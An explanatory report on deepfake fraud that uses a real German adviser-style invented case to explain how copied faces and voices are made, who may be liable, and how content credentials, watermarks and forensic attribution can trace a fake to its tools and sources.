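# When a recorded face or voice is used in fraud: tracing the fake and holding someone liable

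## How a recorded face or voice becomes part of a fraud

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording in which software makes a real person appear to say or do something they never said or did. The word combines "deep learning", the type of machine learning the software uses, and "fake". Film studios and advertisers use the same methods with permission. Fraudsters use them to exploit the trust people have in someone, for instance by making a familiar doctor appear to recommend a supplement or a well-known fund manager appear to invite viewers into an investment group. The software copies the person's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice) from a source recording, which is an existing photo, video or audio file of them.

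A fake can use recordings of several people, whose legal positions differ. A recorded person is anyone whose recorded face, voice or movements went into the fake, with or without consent. The person shown is the recorded person whom viewers or listeners believe they see or hear. The performer is the recorded person who supplies the fake's movements or speech, and whose own face or voice may not appear in it.

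### Reported losses

No official count isolates fraud that used a copied face or voice. Some of the closest figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency that collects reports from people who have lost money. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), people reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, up from $261 million in 2020. Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the 2025 total. The total covers all such scams, including shops that never sent the goods, which inflates it as a measure of deepfake fraud. But it also misses most victims. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

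The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has data closer to the subject because it now tags complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams and a little over $5 million from calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress. The tag also covers chatbot-written messages and fake profiles that copy nobody's face, and it misses cases where the victim never noticed the AI. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reaches a similar view because about 85% of the 2025 investment-fraud complaints, with reported losses of $7.2 billion, fall into a cryptocurrency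 category that the FBI associates with synthetic media. But that association is weak evidence about any one case, so the deepfake share could be some hundreds of millions of dollars a year or several billion.

### From source recording to defrauded viewer

In August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok, which he does not use. Videos there appeared to show him explaining "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and recommending a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, traced the videos to recordings of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference and his May 2025 appearance before a select committee. The most popular video had more than 365,000 views by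 the time TikTok banned the account.

Each step in a chain like this involves someone who might be liable to the recorded person. Whoever filmed and published the source recording usually did so lawfully, which makes them a poor defendant. They can still matter because an organiser or broadcaster, rather than the person on screen, often owns the copyright in the footage. Footage from one event can also be used to fake several people. Full Fact found eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, which seem to draw on a talk at the same conference.

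The fraudster then uses software to make the synthetic face or voice. The company or project that supplies the software is the tool provider, and its exposure to liability depends a good deal on how it supplies it. A commercial service has a customer account, a payment record and perhaps a stored copy of the upload, and it may have promised to check for consent. A free program running on the fraudster's own computer leaves no such records, and its developers may never have dealt with the fraudster.

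The person who operates the tool and edits the file commits the central wrong, but someone else may take much of the profit. Full Fact found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making and sharing deepfakes. The blog linked to supposed guides on choosing people to impersonate and evading platforms' detection. Some links on the accounts contained what looked like referral codes, which sellers use to pay commission to affiliates who send them buyers. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, and Full Fact could not establish whether the links belonged to a formal programme. A claim against a seller would need proof on that point.

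The file reaches its audience through an account, which the fraudster may have opened in a false name, bought or stolen. Ten fake accounts placed more than 1,700 adverts on Facebook and Instagram showing a fake Martin Wolf, the Financial Times columnist. The adverts reached over 970,000 users in the EU alone, and new accounts appeared after some of the old ones were banned. Wolf gives these figures in his column *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (The Irish Times, 2025). The account holder is an obvious defendant if anyone can identify them.

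The platform is the service that carries the fake to its audience, such as a social network or advertising system. With a paid advert, it does more than store a file. Two financial professionals in Florida who sued Meta over adverts using their identities describe the process in *John Suddeth and Sara Perkins v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The advertiser picks an objective, such as starting WhatsApp chats, uploads text, images or video, chooses an audience by demographics and interests, and sets a budget. Meta reviews the advert with automated and human checks, uses machine learning to deliver it where it will draw the most response, and collects the fee. How far these acts make a platform liable is the most contested question in the chain. In the United States, Section 230 shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. In the EU, the hosting exemption protects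 a host unless it knows of illegal content and fails to act.

The advert seldom collects the money. In the scheme that Suddeth and Perkins allege, tapping the advert led to a WhatsApp group where only administrators could post. People posing as the advisers or their assistants sent "buy" instructions for a thinly traded stock and coached members individually through their orders. The viewer's bank, broker or cryptocurrency exchange then carries out the payment. In the United States, victims can rarely get compensation easily from that firm. Customers who are tricked into authorising a payment usually have little right to a refund, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

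### Whose face, whose voice, whose movements

The four relevant techniques are face swapping, lip-syncing, voice cloning and licensed avatars. They differ in how much of each recorded person remains in the output.

Face swapping puts one person's face onto a performer's moving head. The software uses a photo to extract the features that make the face recognisable, then draws a face with those features in each frame of the performer's footage, matching the pose, expression and lighting. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) used four such programs, with one reference image for each face, to build a collection of fakes for testing detectors. The performer's movements, expressions and original sound stay in the video, so the viewer sees the copied face but hears the performer unless the fraudster replaces the soundtrack.

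Lip-syncing takes real footage of a person and redraws the mouth to match new audio. The rest of the face, the gestures and the room come from the source recording. Full Fact describes the Taylor-Robinson videos as real conference footage, subtly altered, which fits this pattern. If the new audio is also synthetic, nobody has performed the new words.

A related method, face reenactment, transfers a performer's expressions, head pose and gaze to the person shown. *TriDF* (2025), another benchmark for deepfake detection, calls the version that moves the whole body "full-body puppetry". *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) explains that reenactment changes the person's motion but keeps their identity, whereas a face swap does the reverse. When reenactment starts from a single still photo, developers call it portrait animation. Of the four portrait-animation programs that Segna and colleagues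 used, two took their movements from a driving video of a performer and two from sound alone.

Anyone who reads an expert's report on such a file should check how it uses "source" and "target". *TriDF* defines the source in reenactment as the performer, while *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the word for the person shown, whose face the software animates. A lawyer who confuses the two meanings could mistake the victim for a participant.

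Voice cloning usually means text-to-speech. The user supplies a script and a recording of someone's voice, and the software reads the script in that voice, with no performer. Developers call the method "zero-shot" when it needs no training on the particular speaker. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), the recording mainly establishes who is speaking, while the text determines the delivery, so a recording of a calm lecture could be used to produce an urgent sales pitch. A short clip conveys timbre, the colour of a voice, but gives little evidence of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 speakers and found that the imitation improved overall as recordings grew to about ten minutes, then levelled off, so a fraudster would probably get a more convincing copy from a podcast than from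 a voicemail greeting.

Voice conversion achieves a similar result but uses a performer. The performer speaks the lines, and the software changes the timbre to that of the person shown. *ProsoCodec* (2026) defines the goal as keeping the performer's words and delivery strictly intact, so the pauses and emphasis in the file are still the performer's.

A licensed avatar is made with much the same software, but the process starts with an actor's consent. The actor records footage and speech for a company, the company builds a digital presenter from the recordings, and its customers type scripts for the presenter to speak. The resulting video combines the actor's face, and often the actor's voice, with the customer's words. Viewers rarely know the actor's name, and in a fraud they may believe the face belongs to a doctor or broker who does not exist.

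| Technique | Face | Movements | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | Person shown | Performer | Performer, unless the fraudster replaces or converts it |
| Lip-syncing | Person shown, with a synthetic mouth | Person shown, except the mouth | Cloned, or any other speaker |
| Face reenactment | Person shown | Performer, or synthetic if sound drives it | Cloned, or any other speaker |
| Voice cloning from text | None | None | Person shown, with synthetic delivery |
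| Voice conversion | None | None | Timbre of the person shown, delivery of the performer |
| Licensed avatar | Licensing actor | Actor's recorded movements, or synthetic ones | Licensing actor, or a stock voice |

Fraudsters can combine these methods. Segna and colleagues made clips that paired one participant's face with another's voice. A fraudulent video could contain a broker's face, a hired performer's movements and a voice actor's speech, and those three people would have very different complaints.

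### Copied, licensed or hired

The largest legal difference between recorded people is what they agreed to. Taylor-Robinson and Wolf were copied without consent, having agreed at most to the original recording. The person copied need not be famous, and Suddeth and Perkins allege that scammers impersonate local advisers as well as national figures. The fraud does not require AI either, since the adverts that used Suddeth's identity carried his name, a headshot and invented quotations. Pelley (2026), in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, reported in September that patients were still losing money to adverts with the likenesses of prominent Canadian doctors.

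Some people license their likeness for synthetic use and then lose control of it. An actor may sell a company the right to use their avatar in training videos, and later find the avatar being used to sell shares. The dispute then starts with what the contract allowed the company and its customers to do. If a stranger with no link to the company copies the avatar from a public video, the actor is in much the same position as Wolf.

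People hired to perform in fraudulent calls sit in front of a camera while software puts another face over theirs. Some know what the call is for, some do not, and some have no choice. The FBI describes cryptocurrency scam operations in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour. *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) cites United Nations estimates that hundreds of thousands of workers are trapped in the region's scam centres. Neither source gives the number who appear on screen. These performers may need to defend themselves against accusations of fraud before they can pursue a claim of their own.

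### Two victims with different claims

Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* describes a 61-year-old former police officer in Belfast who lost £2,350 after seeing two Facebook adverts on the same day. In the first, Keir Starmer and Piers Morgan seemed to discuss investment bonds. In the second, Martin Lewis, the British consumer-finance broadcaster, seemed to promote the same bonds. The losses of the people shown in such adverts are harder to measure. Suddeth and Perkins list diverted clients, complaints, the cost of monitoring and lawyers, and exposure to regulators. Wolf wrote of the shock of becoming "an unwitting part of such a scam".

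The viewer and the person shown therefore have different legal claims. The viewer's claim concerns the deception and the money paid because of it. In Bouck v. Meta, for instance, investors who say they lost more than $300 million are suing for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment, after adverts impersonated a Bank of America executive. The person shown has a claim over the use of their identity. In US states this is often based on the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's identity, and in civil-law countries such as Germany on a personality right, which protects a person's image, voice and dignity. The person shown does not normally have to prove that any viewer paid.

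A remedy for one victim can do nothing for the other. Removing the advert protects the doctor's name but returns no money to the patient. *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud* (Wolf, 2025) proposes that people tricked by fraudulent adverts should be able to sue platforms for full reimbursement. That would do little directly for a columnist whose face was in the advert, though it might give platforms a reason to stop the next one.

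### An invented case: the adviser's webinar

The following case is invented. A financial adviser in Germany gives a 45-minute webinar on saving for retirement and posts the recording on her firm's public website. A fraudster downloads it, uploads ten minutes of her speech to a commercial voice-cloning tool and types a script in German and English offering places in a private investment group with high daily returns. A free lip-syncing program matches her mouth movements to the new audio. The fraudster opens an account in a false name on a large social network and pays for adverts aimed at users in Germany and California. A button under the video opens a chat group, where "assistants" collect deposits. Viewers in both places lose money.

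The adviser is the person shown and the only recorded person in the advert. No performer was involved, because the voice was generated from typed text and the gestures came from her own webinar. She has never licensed her face or voice to anyone and has no contract with the voice-cloning company. She learns of the advert when a client sends her a screenshot. She does not yet know who paid for it, which tools produced it or how many people have seen it.

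## What a content credential says about a fake

The adviser's client sent her a screenshot, which is a new picture and contains none of the data stored in the advert's own file. That file might contain a content credential, a signed record of how software made and edited it. If the adviser can get a copy with the record intact, it may show which company's tool cloned her voice. In the best case, it could also identify her webinar as the source recording.

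The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit, writes the technical standard for these records. The current version, 2.4, covers the usual picture, video and sound formats, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

### How a tool builds the record

A content credential contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as "this software created the audio at 21:14" or "an AI model generated it". The tool that creates the credential lists these assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. A validator, the program that reads credentials, can check that the holder of the key signed the claim and that nobody has altered it since. "Content credential" is the everyday name for this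 package, which C2PA calls a manifest.

Every manifest must include an assertion that ties it to its file. The tool runs the file's data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string and produces a different string if even one bit changes. The manifest stores this string, h = H(x) for the file x, and the validator accepts a file y only if H(y) = h. If someone moves the manifest from a genuine video to a fake, the two values differ. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that re-encoding a picture or converting its format also breaks the match, even when the picture looks the same.

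For a recorded person, the most useful assertion is the list of actions. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how AI tools should fill it in. The first action is "created" for something new or "opened" for an existing file, and later entries cover steps such as editing the file or placing another file in it. For each AI step the tool gives the time, the name and version of the software, and a source type. The source type is a code from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, maintains. Three codes cover generative AI:

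- *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*: a model made the whole file, without directly using existing media as a primary input.
- *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*: a generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the file.
- *compositeSynthetic*: the file combines several elements, and at least one came from generative AI.

The tool can also mark which part of the file the AI changed. In C2PA's example, AI replaced a face in a video, inside a given rectangle, between seconds 32.5 and 47. The entry labels the person "Speaker A", so a tool could follow this example without naming either the person shown or the performer.

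The manifest lists the source files as ingredients and records how each relates to the new file. A "parentOf" ingredient is the file the user opened and edited. A "componentOf" ingredient is a file the user placed inside another, such as a soundtrack. An "inputTo" ingredient is something given to a model to produce the output, such as a text prompt or a reference picture.

### Who signs, and who vouches for the signer

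The signer is normally the company behind the software, not the person using it. Since version 2.0, the standard has concentrated on what C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* calls "machine" identity, meaning the application, service or device that made or changed the content. The claim also separates two lists of assertions. The signer makes the "created" assertions and answers for them, while the "gathered" assertions come from elsewhere and the signer does not adopt them. If a user typed "the adviser approved this video" into a form, the software could include that as a gathered assertion without the signer taking responsibility for it. An expert who reads a credential for a court should report which list each statement comes from.

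Anyone can create a key and sign a manifest with it, so C2PA keeps a trust list. A validator reports a credential as "valid" if the record and the file are intact, and as "trusted" if the signer is also on the list. A fraudster who wrote a signing program could attach a valid record stating that a camera had filmed the fake, but the record would not be trusted. C2PA launched a conformance programme for companies' products in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026.

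Neither result shows whether the content is true. C2PA writes in its explainer that credentials provide no judgement about whether the data in them is "true", only whether it is well formed, free from tampering and from a known signer. The small "Cr" logo that marks files with credentials is even weaker evidence, and only a check of the file itself counts, because a fraudster can paste the logo onto a picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists this attack.

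### Putting a person's name in the record

A person or organisation can sign a file by name using an extension to the standard. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an extra assertion in which someone proves control of a digital identity and states their role in making the file. They sign with their own credential, separately from the tool. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions*, part of the documentation for a set of open-source tools, describes two ways to do this. A large organisation such as a news publisher can sign with its own certificate, and an individual can use an aggregator, a third party that collects and verifies evidence of their identity.

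The adviser could use this on her genuine webinars so that clients can check them. A fraudster has no reason to sign a fake with their own name, but might well try to sign it with hers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can issue themselves one type of identifier, and that software which trusted it "would let an attacker assert any identity". The Initiative's own software therefore trusts only issuers on an explicit list for such aggregated identities. A name in this field is only as reliable as the issuer's checks.

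Privacy groups also object to the fields because they could identify the person who made a file. The World Privacy Forum, which has published a long report on the standard, describes it as a basis for "detailed, automated, encoded and shareable data" about media and the people who make it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker's distributors require content credentials, so she uses editing software that attaches them. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. Later she wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the record in the file might identify her.

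C2PA replies that the core standard does not cover people's identity, that the identity fields are an optional extension, and that anyone who uses them should consider privacy first. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not help the filmmaker much, because her distributors chose the software and the software's maker chose the fields. Compulsory names would also do little for people whose likeness someone has stolen, because a fraudster using a free program on their own computer would ignore the rule that the filmmaker would have to obey.

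### The record on the adviser's video

Suppose both of the fraudster's tools, the commercial voice cloner and the free lip-syncing program, attached credentials as C2PA recommends. The voice cloner would sign the audio file. The lip-syncing program would sign the finished video and list the webinar and the audio as ingredients. The table uses C2PA's fields with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | What the adviser learns |
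|---|---|---|
| **Video:** signature | Certificate of the lip-syncing program's developer | Whose software signed the record |
| Hash | Value computed from the finished video | Whether anyone has changed the protected data since |
| Action: opened | Webinar recording, as "parentOf" ingredient | Which file the edit began from |
| Action: edited | 3 November 2026, 21:40; program and version; *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*; rectangle around the mouth | When and where AI changed the picture |
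| Action: placed | Audio file, as "componentOf" ingredient | That the soundtrack came from another file |
| **Audio:** signature | Certificate of the voice-cloning company | Which company may hold the customer's records |
| Action: created | 3 November 2026, 21:14; tool and version; *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* | That a model generated the speech, and when |
| AI disclosure | Type of model (compulsory in this assertion), name of model (optional) | Which model produced the voice |
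| "inputTo" ingredient | Script in German and English | The words that the fraudster typed |
| "inputTo" ingredient | Ten minutes of the adviser's speech | Which recording supplied the voice |
| Identity assertion | None | Nothing about the user |

Some of these entries are uncertain even if the tool attaches a credential. The code for fully generated media excludes output that directly uses existing media as a primary input, so the voice company would have to decide whether ten minutes of the adviser's speech counts as a primary input. The script might be missing, because C2PA tells developers to get the prompt author's consent before embedding the prompt.

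If both signatures check out, the adviser can show that the voice-cloning company's software issued a statement that its model generated the speech in this audio at 21:14 on 3 November. She can write to the company with an exact time and a software version, far more than she could learn from the screenshot. The company may be able to match these details to a customer account.

The record does not identify her as the person shown. The "edited" entry describes a rectangle, and a voice tool does not have to enter the speaker's name. The record does not show whether she consented, and a licensed avatar could carry the same entries. It also does not show who typed the script or whether the promised returns were real. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence that media files can carry, adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the fraudster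 first edited the webinar in an ordinary program, that step would be missing from the record.

### Could the record lead back to the webinar?

Content credentials can link a fake to its source recording, and this works best if the webinar had a credential of its own. Suppose the adviser's recording software signed the webinar before she posted it. According to C2PA's guide for developers, when a reference file has its own manifest, the tool should include a link to that manifest and its signature. The record on the cloned audio would then contain the record of the webinar, including the hash of the original file.

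Most readers could not check that last part. C2PA explains that the new file does not usually contain the ingredient's data, so a validator has nothing to compare with the ingredient's hash. The tool validates the ingredient when the user adds it and stores the result. But the adviser still has her original, so an expert could compute its hash and compare it with the value in the copied record. A match, together with the tool's signed note that the upload had passed validation, would be strong evidence that the fraudster gave the tool her file.

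All of the following would have to happen first:

| Condition | Who has to cooperate | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The webinar has a credential when the fraudster downloads it | The adviser, her recording software and her web host | The software adds none, or the website re-encodes the video |
| The fraudster uploads her file, or a clip from an editor that carries the record forward | The fraudster, unwittingly | They make a screen recording or extract the sound with an ordinary editor |
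| The voice tool reads and validates the record, then lists the file as an ingredient | The voice-cloning company | It skips the step, which C2PA's guide recommends but does not enforce |
| The lip-syncing program keeps the audio's record | The program's developers | The program ignores credentials |
| Later software leaves the history complete | Everyone who edits the file | A tool prunes or summarises the history, as the standard allows |
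| The adviser obtains a copy with the record intact | The platform, or someone with the original upload | The platform removes the record |
| Validators accept every signature in the chain | Certificate authorities and makers of validators | A certificate has expired, or its issuer has revoked it |

Few recordings today would meet even the first condition. IPTC runs a crawler that checks the pictures it collects for C2PA data. By 1 July 2026 it had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Webinars may differ, but there is little reason to expect a much higher rate. The fraudster can also break the chain at several points without trying. In the invented case, the free lip-syncing program would probably break it.

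A complete chain would help more in tracing the voice than the picture. An investigator can often recognise the footage behind a lip-synced video, as Full Fact did with the Taylor-Robinson fakes. Cloned speech from a new script gives no such clue to its source, and the adviser may have dozens of recordings online. The ingredient entry could identify the recording the fraudster used, and so who owns its copyright.

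### Signatures that validate when they should not

If the signatures are not secure, a fake with a camera's credential could pass as genuine footage of the recorded person. And if that person relies on a credential in court, the defendant will look for weaknesses in the signatures as reasons to doubt it.

In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Within days a user, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple-exposure function could make it sign a picture that another camera had taken. He did not have to crack the encryption, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended its photo authentication service, according to its notice to customers in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. It then revoked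 every certificate it had issued.

Revocation works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on 22 September that the available tools did not check by default, and that Horshack's pictures failed once someone forced the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November and reports a test of a picture of this kind more than six months later. Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. A second validator in C2PA's conformance programme reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

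That test was part of the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, by Golaszewski and colleagues from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the security firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined the specification, several validators and the conformance programme, and used formal methods, which check mathematically whether a protocol meets its goals. C2PA claims that validators can detect tampering with the credential and changes to the protected part of the file. The researchers conclude that the standard achieves neither, partly because it makes the check for revoked certificates optional.

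Some of their findings bear directly on the adviser's case:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted time stamp, which an outside service adds, so someone can replace it without detection. The time in the "created" action is safer evidence because the tool's own signature covers it, although it depends on the tool's clock.
- The standard lets a tool leave part of the file outside the hash. The researchers changed the location data in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming validator displayed the false location.
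- Credentials can lapse. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot project validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. A lawsuit can easily last longer than that, so the adviser should have an expert validate the file and document the result early.
- The conformance programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and nobody examines the source code.

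In a paper that answers common questions about the standard, C2PA (2025) stresses that the standard builds on established, "battle-tested" technologies. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that this is true of the underlying cryptography but criticize how the standard combines its parts. They report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

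A more recent attack worked against the camera app on Google's Pixel phones, which has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. In August, Buchanan (2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*) published an AI-generated picture that validates as an unedited photograph from that app, and a video that YouTube describes as "captured with a camera". The weakness is in the phone's security, and Buchanan argues that nobody can realistically patch it on existing devices.

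Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using credentials as legal evidence for now. That is sound advice where a credential would be the only proof, for instance that a video came straight from a camera. It is too strict for the adviser, who would use the credential as a lead to the voice-cloning company, whose own logs could confirm or contradict it. The lead could still be false, because an attacker can strip a manifest and attach another with different assertions.

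### What platforms do with the record

Commercial tools now attach credentials fairly widely. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, found C2PA data in pictures or videos from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway. Platforms have done less to preserve them. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a Washington Post reporter generated a video with OpenAI's Sora app in October 2025 and confirmed that it carried a credential with the words "Issued by OpenAI". The newspaper then posted the video on eight platforms with their default settings, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

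That test used only one clip and is more than a year old. Later audits are larger, but they measure whether platforms label AI content, not whether they keep the record. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 correctly. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 pictures and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures.

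Some of the failures began with the tools, because Meta did not seem to add credentials to the output of its own AI site. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the files from OpenAI. TikTok later joined C2PA's steering committee, in July 2026, though membership alone proves little. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were already on the committee when their platforms stripped the credentials from the Post's video.

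A platform may have read a content credential even if it does not display it. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. The adviser should therefore ask the social network to preserve the file as the advertiser uploaded it, along with any credential data the network extracted. The copy she saves from her screen will probably contain no credential data.

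A missing credential proves little about how someone made the video. According to C2PA, a credential may be missing because the tool never attached one or because someone later removed it. To address removal, C2PA offers a "durable" credential, which adds a hidden watermark or a stored fingerprint of the content so that a validator can find a copy of the credential online. This helps the adviser only if the tool provider set it up before the fraudster downloaded the file.

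## Tracing a fake that carries no credential

The adviser's saved copy of the advert will probably contain no credential data, so an expert has to work from the picture and sound alone. Source tracing is forensic analysis that tries to infer from this material which tool made a fake, which performer drove it and which source recording supplied the likeness. A method that identifies one of these rarely identifies the others. A watermark, for example, can lead an expert to the company whose model generated a voice without showing whose voice the model copied. No performer drove the fake in the adviser's case, so the expert would look only for the tool and the source recording.

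### Watermarks that the tool adds

A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, which a matching detector can read. It can therefore survive a screenshot or re-save, which would usually strip a content credential. Several large companies now use SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures. After a model generates a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes changes to it that are too small for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, looks for these changes and does not need the unmarked original. The mark also holds a payload, a string of bits that Google can adapt to different models, users and deployments. A longer payload or a more robust mark is harder to hide.

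For more than a year, only selected testers could use Google's general detector. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Google opened the detector to everyone in early October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

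The portal gives one of two results, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, and for video and sound the portal shows which segments carry the mark. The adviser still won't know which company to write to, but she could narrow it down with the companies' own checkers. The Gemini app recognises only content from Google's tools, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, and Simons reports that OpenAI's site recognises only content from OpenAI's. She should upload the best copy she can get, because heavy compression weakens the watermark. She should test the soundtrack separately, because a mark in the sound alone would point to the voice-cloning tool.

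She could conclude very little from a negative result. The fraudster may have used a company outside the scheme, or later editing may have damaged the mark. Someone who runs an open-source program on their own computer can often switch off the step that adds a watermark. In the invented case, the voice-cloning tool and the free lip-syncing program may both have no connection with SynthID.

A positive result is much stronger, but an innocent person may have used a tool that adds the mark to brighten the footage before the fraudster found it. Gowal and colleagues also list forgery as a threat, where an attacker adds the mark to a file the tool never made, and they accept that perfect security is impossible. The best published accuracy figure is for pictures. Rijo reports that a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked pictures across worst-case alterations, at a setting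 that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. These figures cannot be assumed to hold for a voice track that a social network has compressed twice.

Audio watermarks work similarly, spreading the signal through the frequencies of the sound. In 2025, Wen and colleagues tested nine published audio watermarks against many kinds of distortion and deliberate attack, and none survived all of them. A voice-cloning company may also use a private mark that only its own staff can read, so the adviser can ask each likely company to run its detector on her file and decode any payload it finds.

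### Traces that the software leaves by accident

Generators also leave unintended traces. The way each one produces pictures or sound creates small statistical regularities, which a classifier can learn to recognise from enough samples of each tool's output. This method, called generator attribution, goes further than ordinary deepfake detection, which can correctly identify a video as synthetic without identifying its origin.

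Compression matters because social networks re-encode nearly everything. Vahdati and colleagues found in 2024 that a classifier could still attribute fully synthetic video to its generator after re-compression in the very common H.264 format. The classifier performed poorly on video from a tool it had not been trained on, but improved once the team gave it a few examples. An expert's accuracy on older tools is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a newly released one.

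A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will always name something, even when the real tool is absent from the list. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024*, describe a way round this for voice conversion. Their system turns each recording into a point in a space where samples from the same program cluster together. It measures the distance d₁ from the new recording to the nearest cluster centre and d₂ to the second nearest, then computes

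R = d₁ / d₂.

If R is below 0.4, the system names the nearest program. Otherwise it reports an unknown one. For example, distances of 3 and 10 give R = 0.3, so the system names the nearest program, while distances of 6 and 10 give R = 0.6, so it reports an unknown one. An expert is more useful to a court if the software can report that a fake matches none of the known programs.

Even a correct attribution may identify only a family of models, not a product. *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that strong voice-conversion programs mostly derive from a few mainstream designs. Several companies may sell services that run the same open model, and the fraudster may have run it at home. This kind of attribution therefore helps most in deciding which companies to contact first.

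### The performer's face

In 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about HK$200 million after a video call with what seemed to be the company's finance chief and other executives. If somebody controlled those faces and voices live, as *Expose Your Disguise* describes, the police might be able to identify that person.

A face-swapped video can retain enough of the performer's identity to help trace them. The software is meant to replace that identity and keep only attributes such as expression and pose, but it separates the two imperfectly. *FaceTracer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial faces of six identities that shared almost the same expression. A simple classifier could tell the six apart with more than 99% accuracy, using data that was supposed to describe only the expression.

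FaceTracer extracts the mixed identity from a swapped face and removes the part that belongs to the person shown, using a reference photo if one is available. It then searches a pool of known faces for the closest match to what remains, to identify the performer behind the swap. Much of the useful information comes from the hair, face shape, cheeks and forehead, which swapping changes only slightly. On four swapping programs it had trained on, FaceTracer's first choice was the right performer in 91.8% to 99.4% of tests. An ordinary face-recognition program was right in at most 0.09%, because it recognised the person shown instead.

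The results outside those conditions are uneven. FaceTracer performed well on JPEG-compressed images, on fakes in which the attacker had swapped the face twice, and on 50 images from two commercial apps. Accuracy fell on two programs that separate identity from attributes less explicitly, one of which uses diffusion, the method behind many newer image generators. FaceTracer was also weak on single frames of low-resolution video, but improved with more frames. It dates from 2024, so an expert using it today would have to show that it works on the current program in question.

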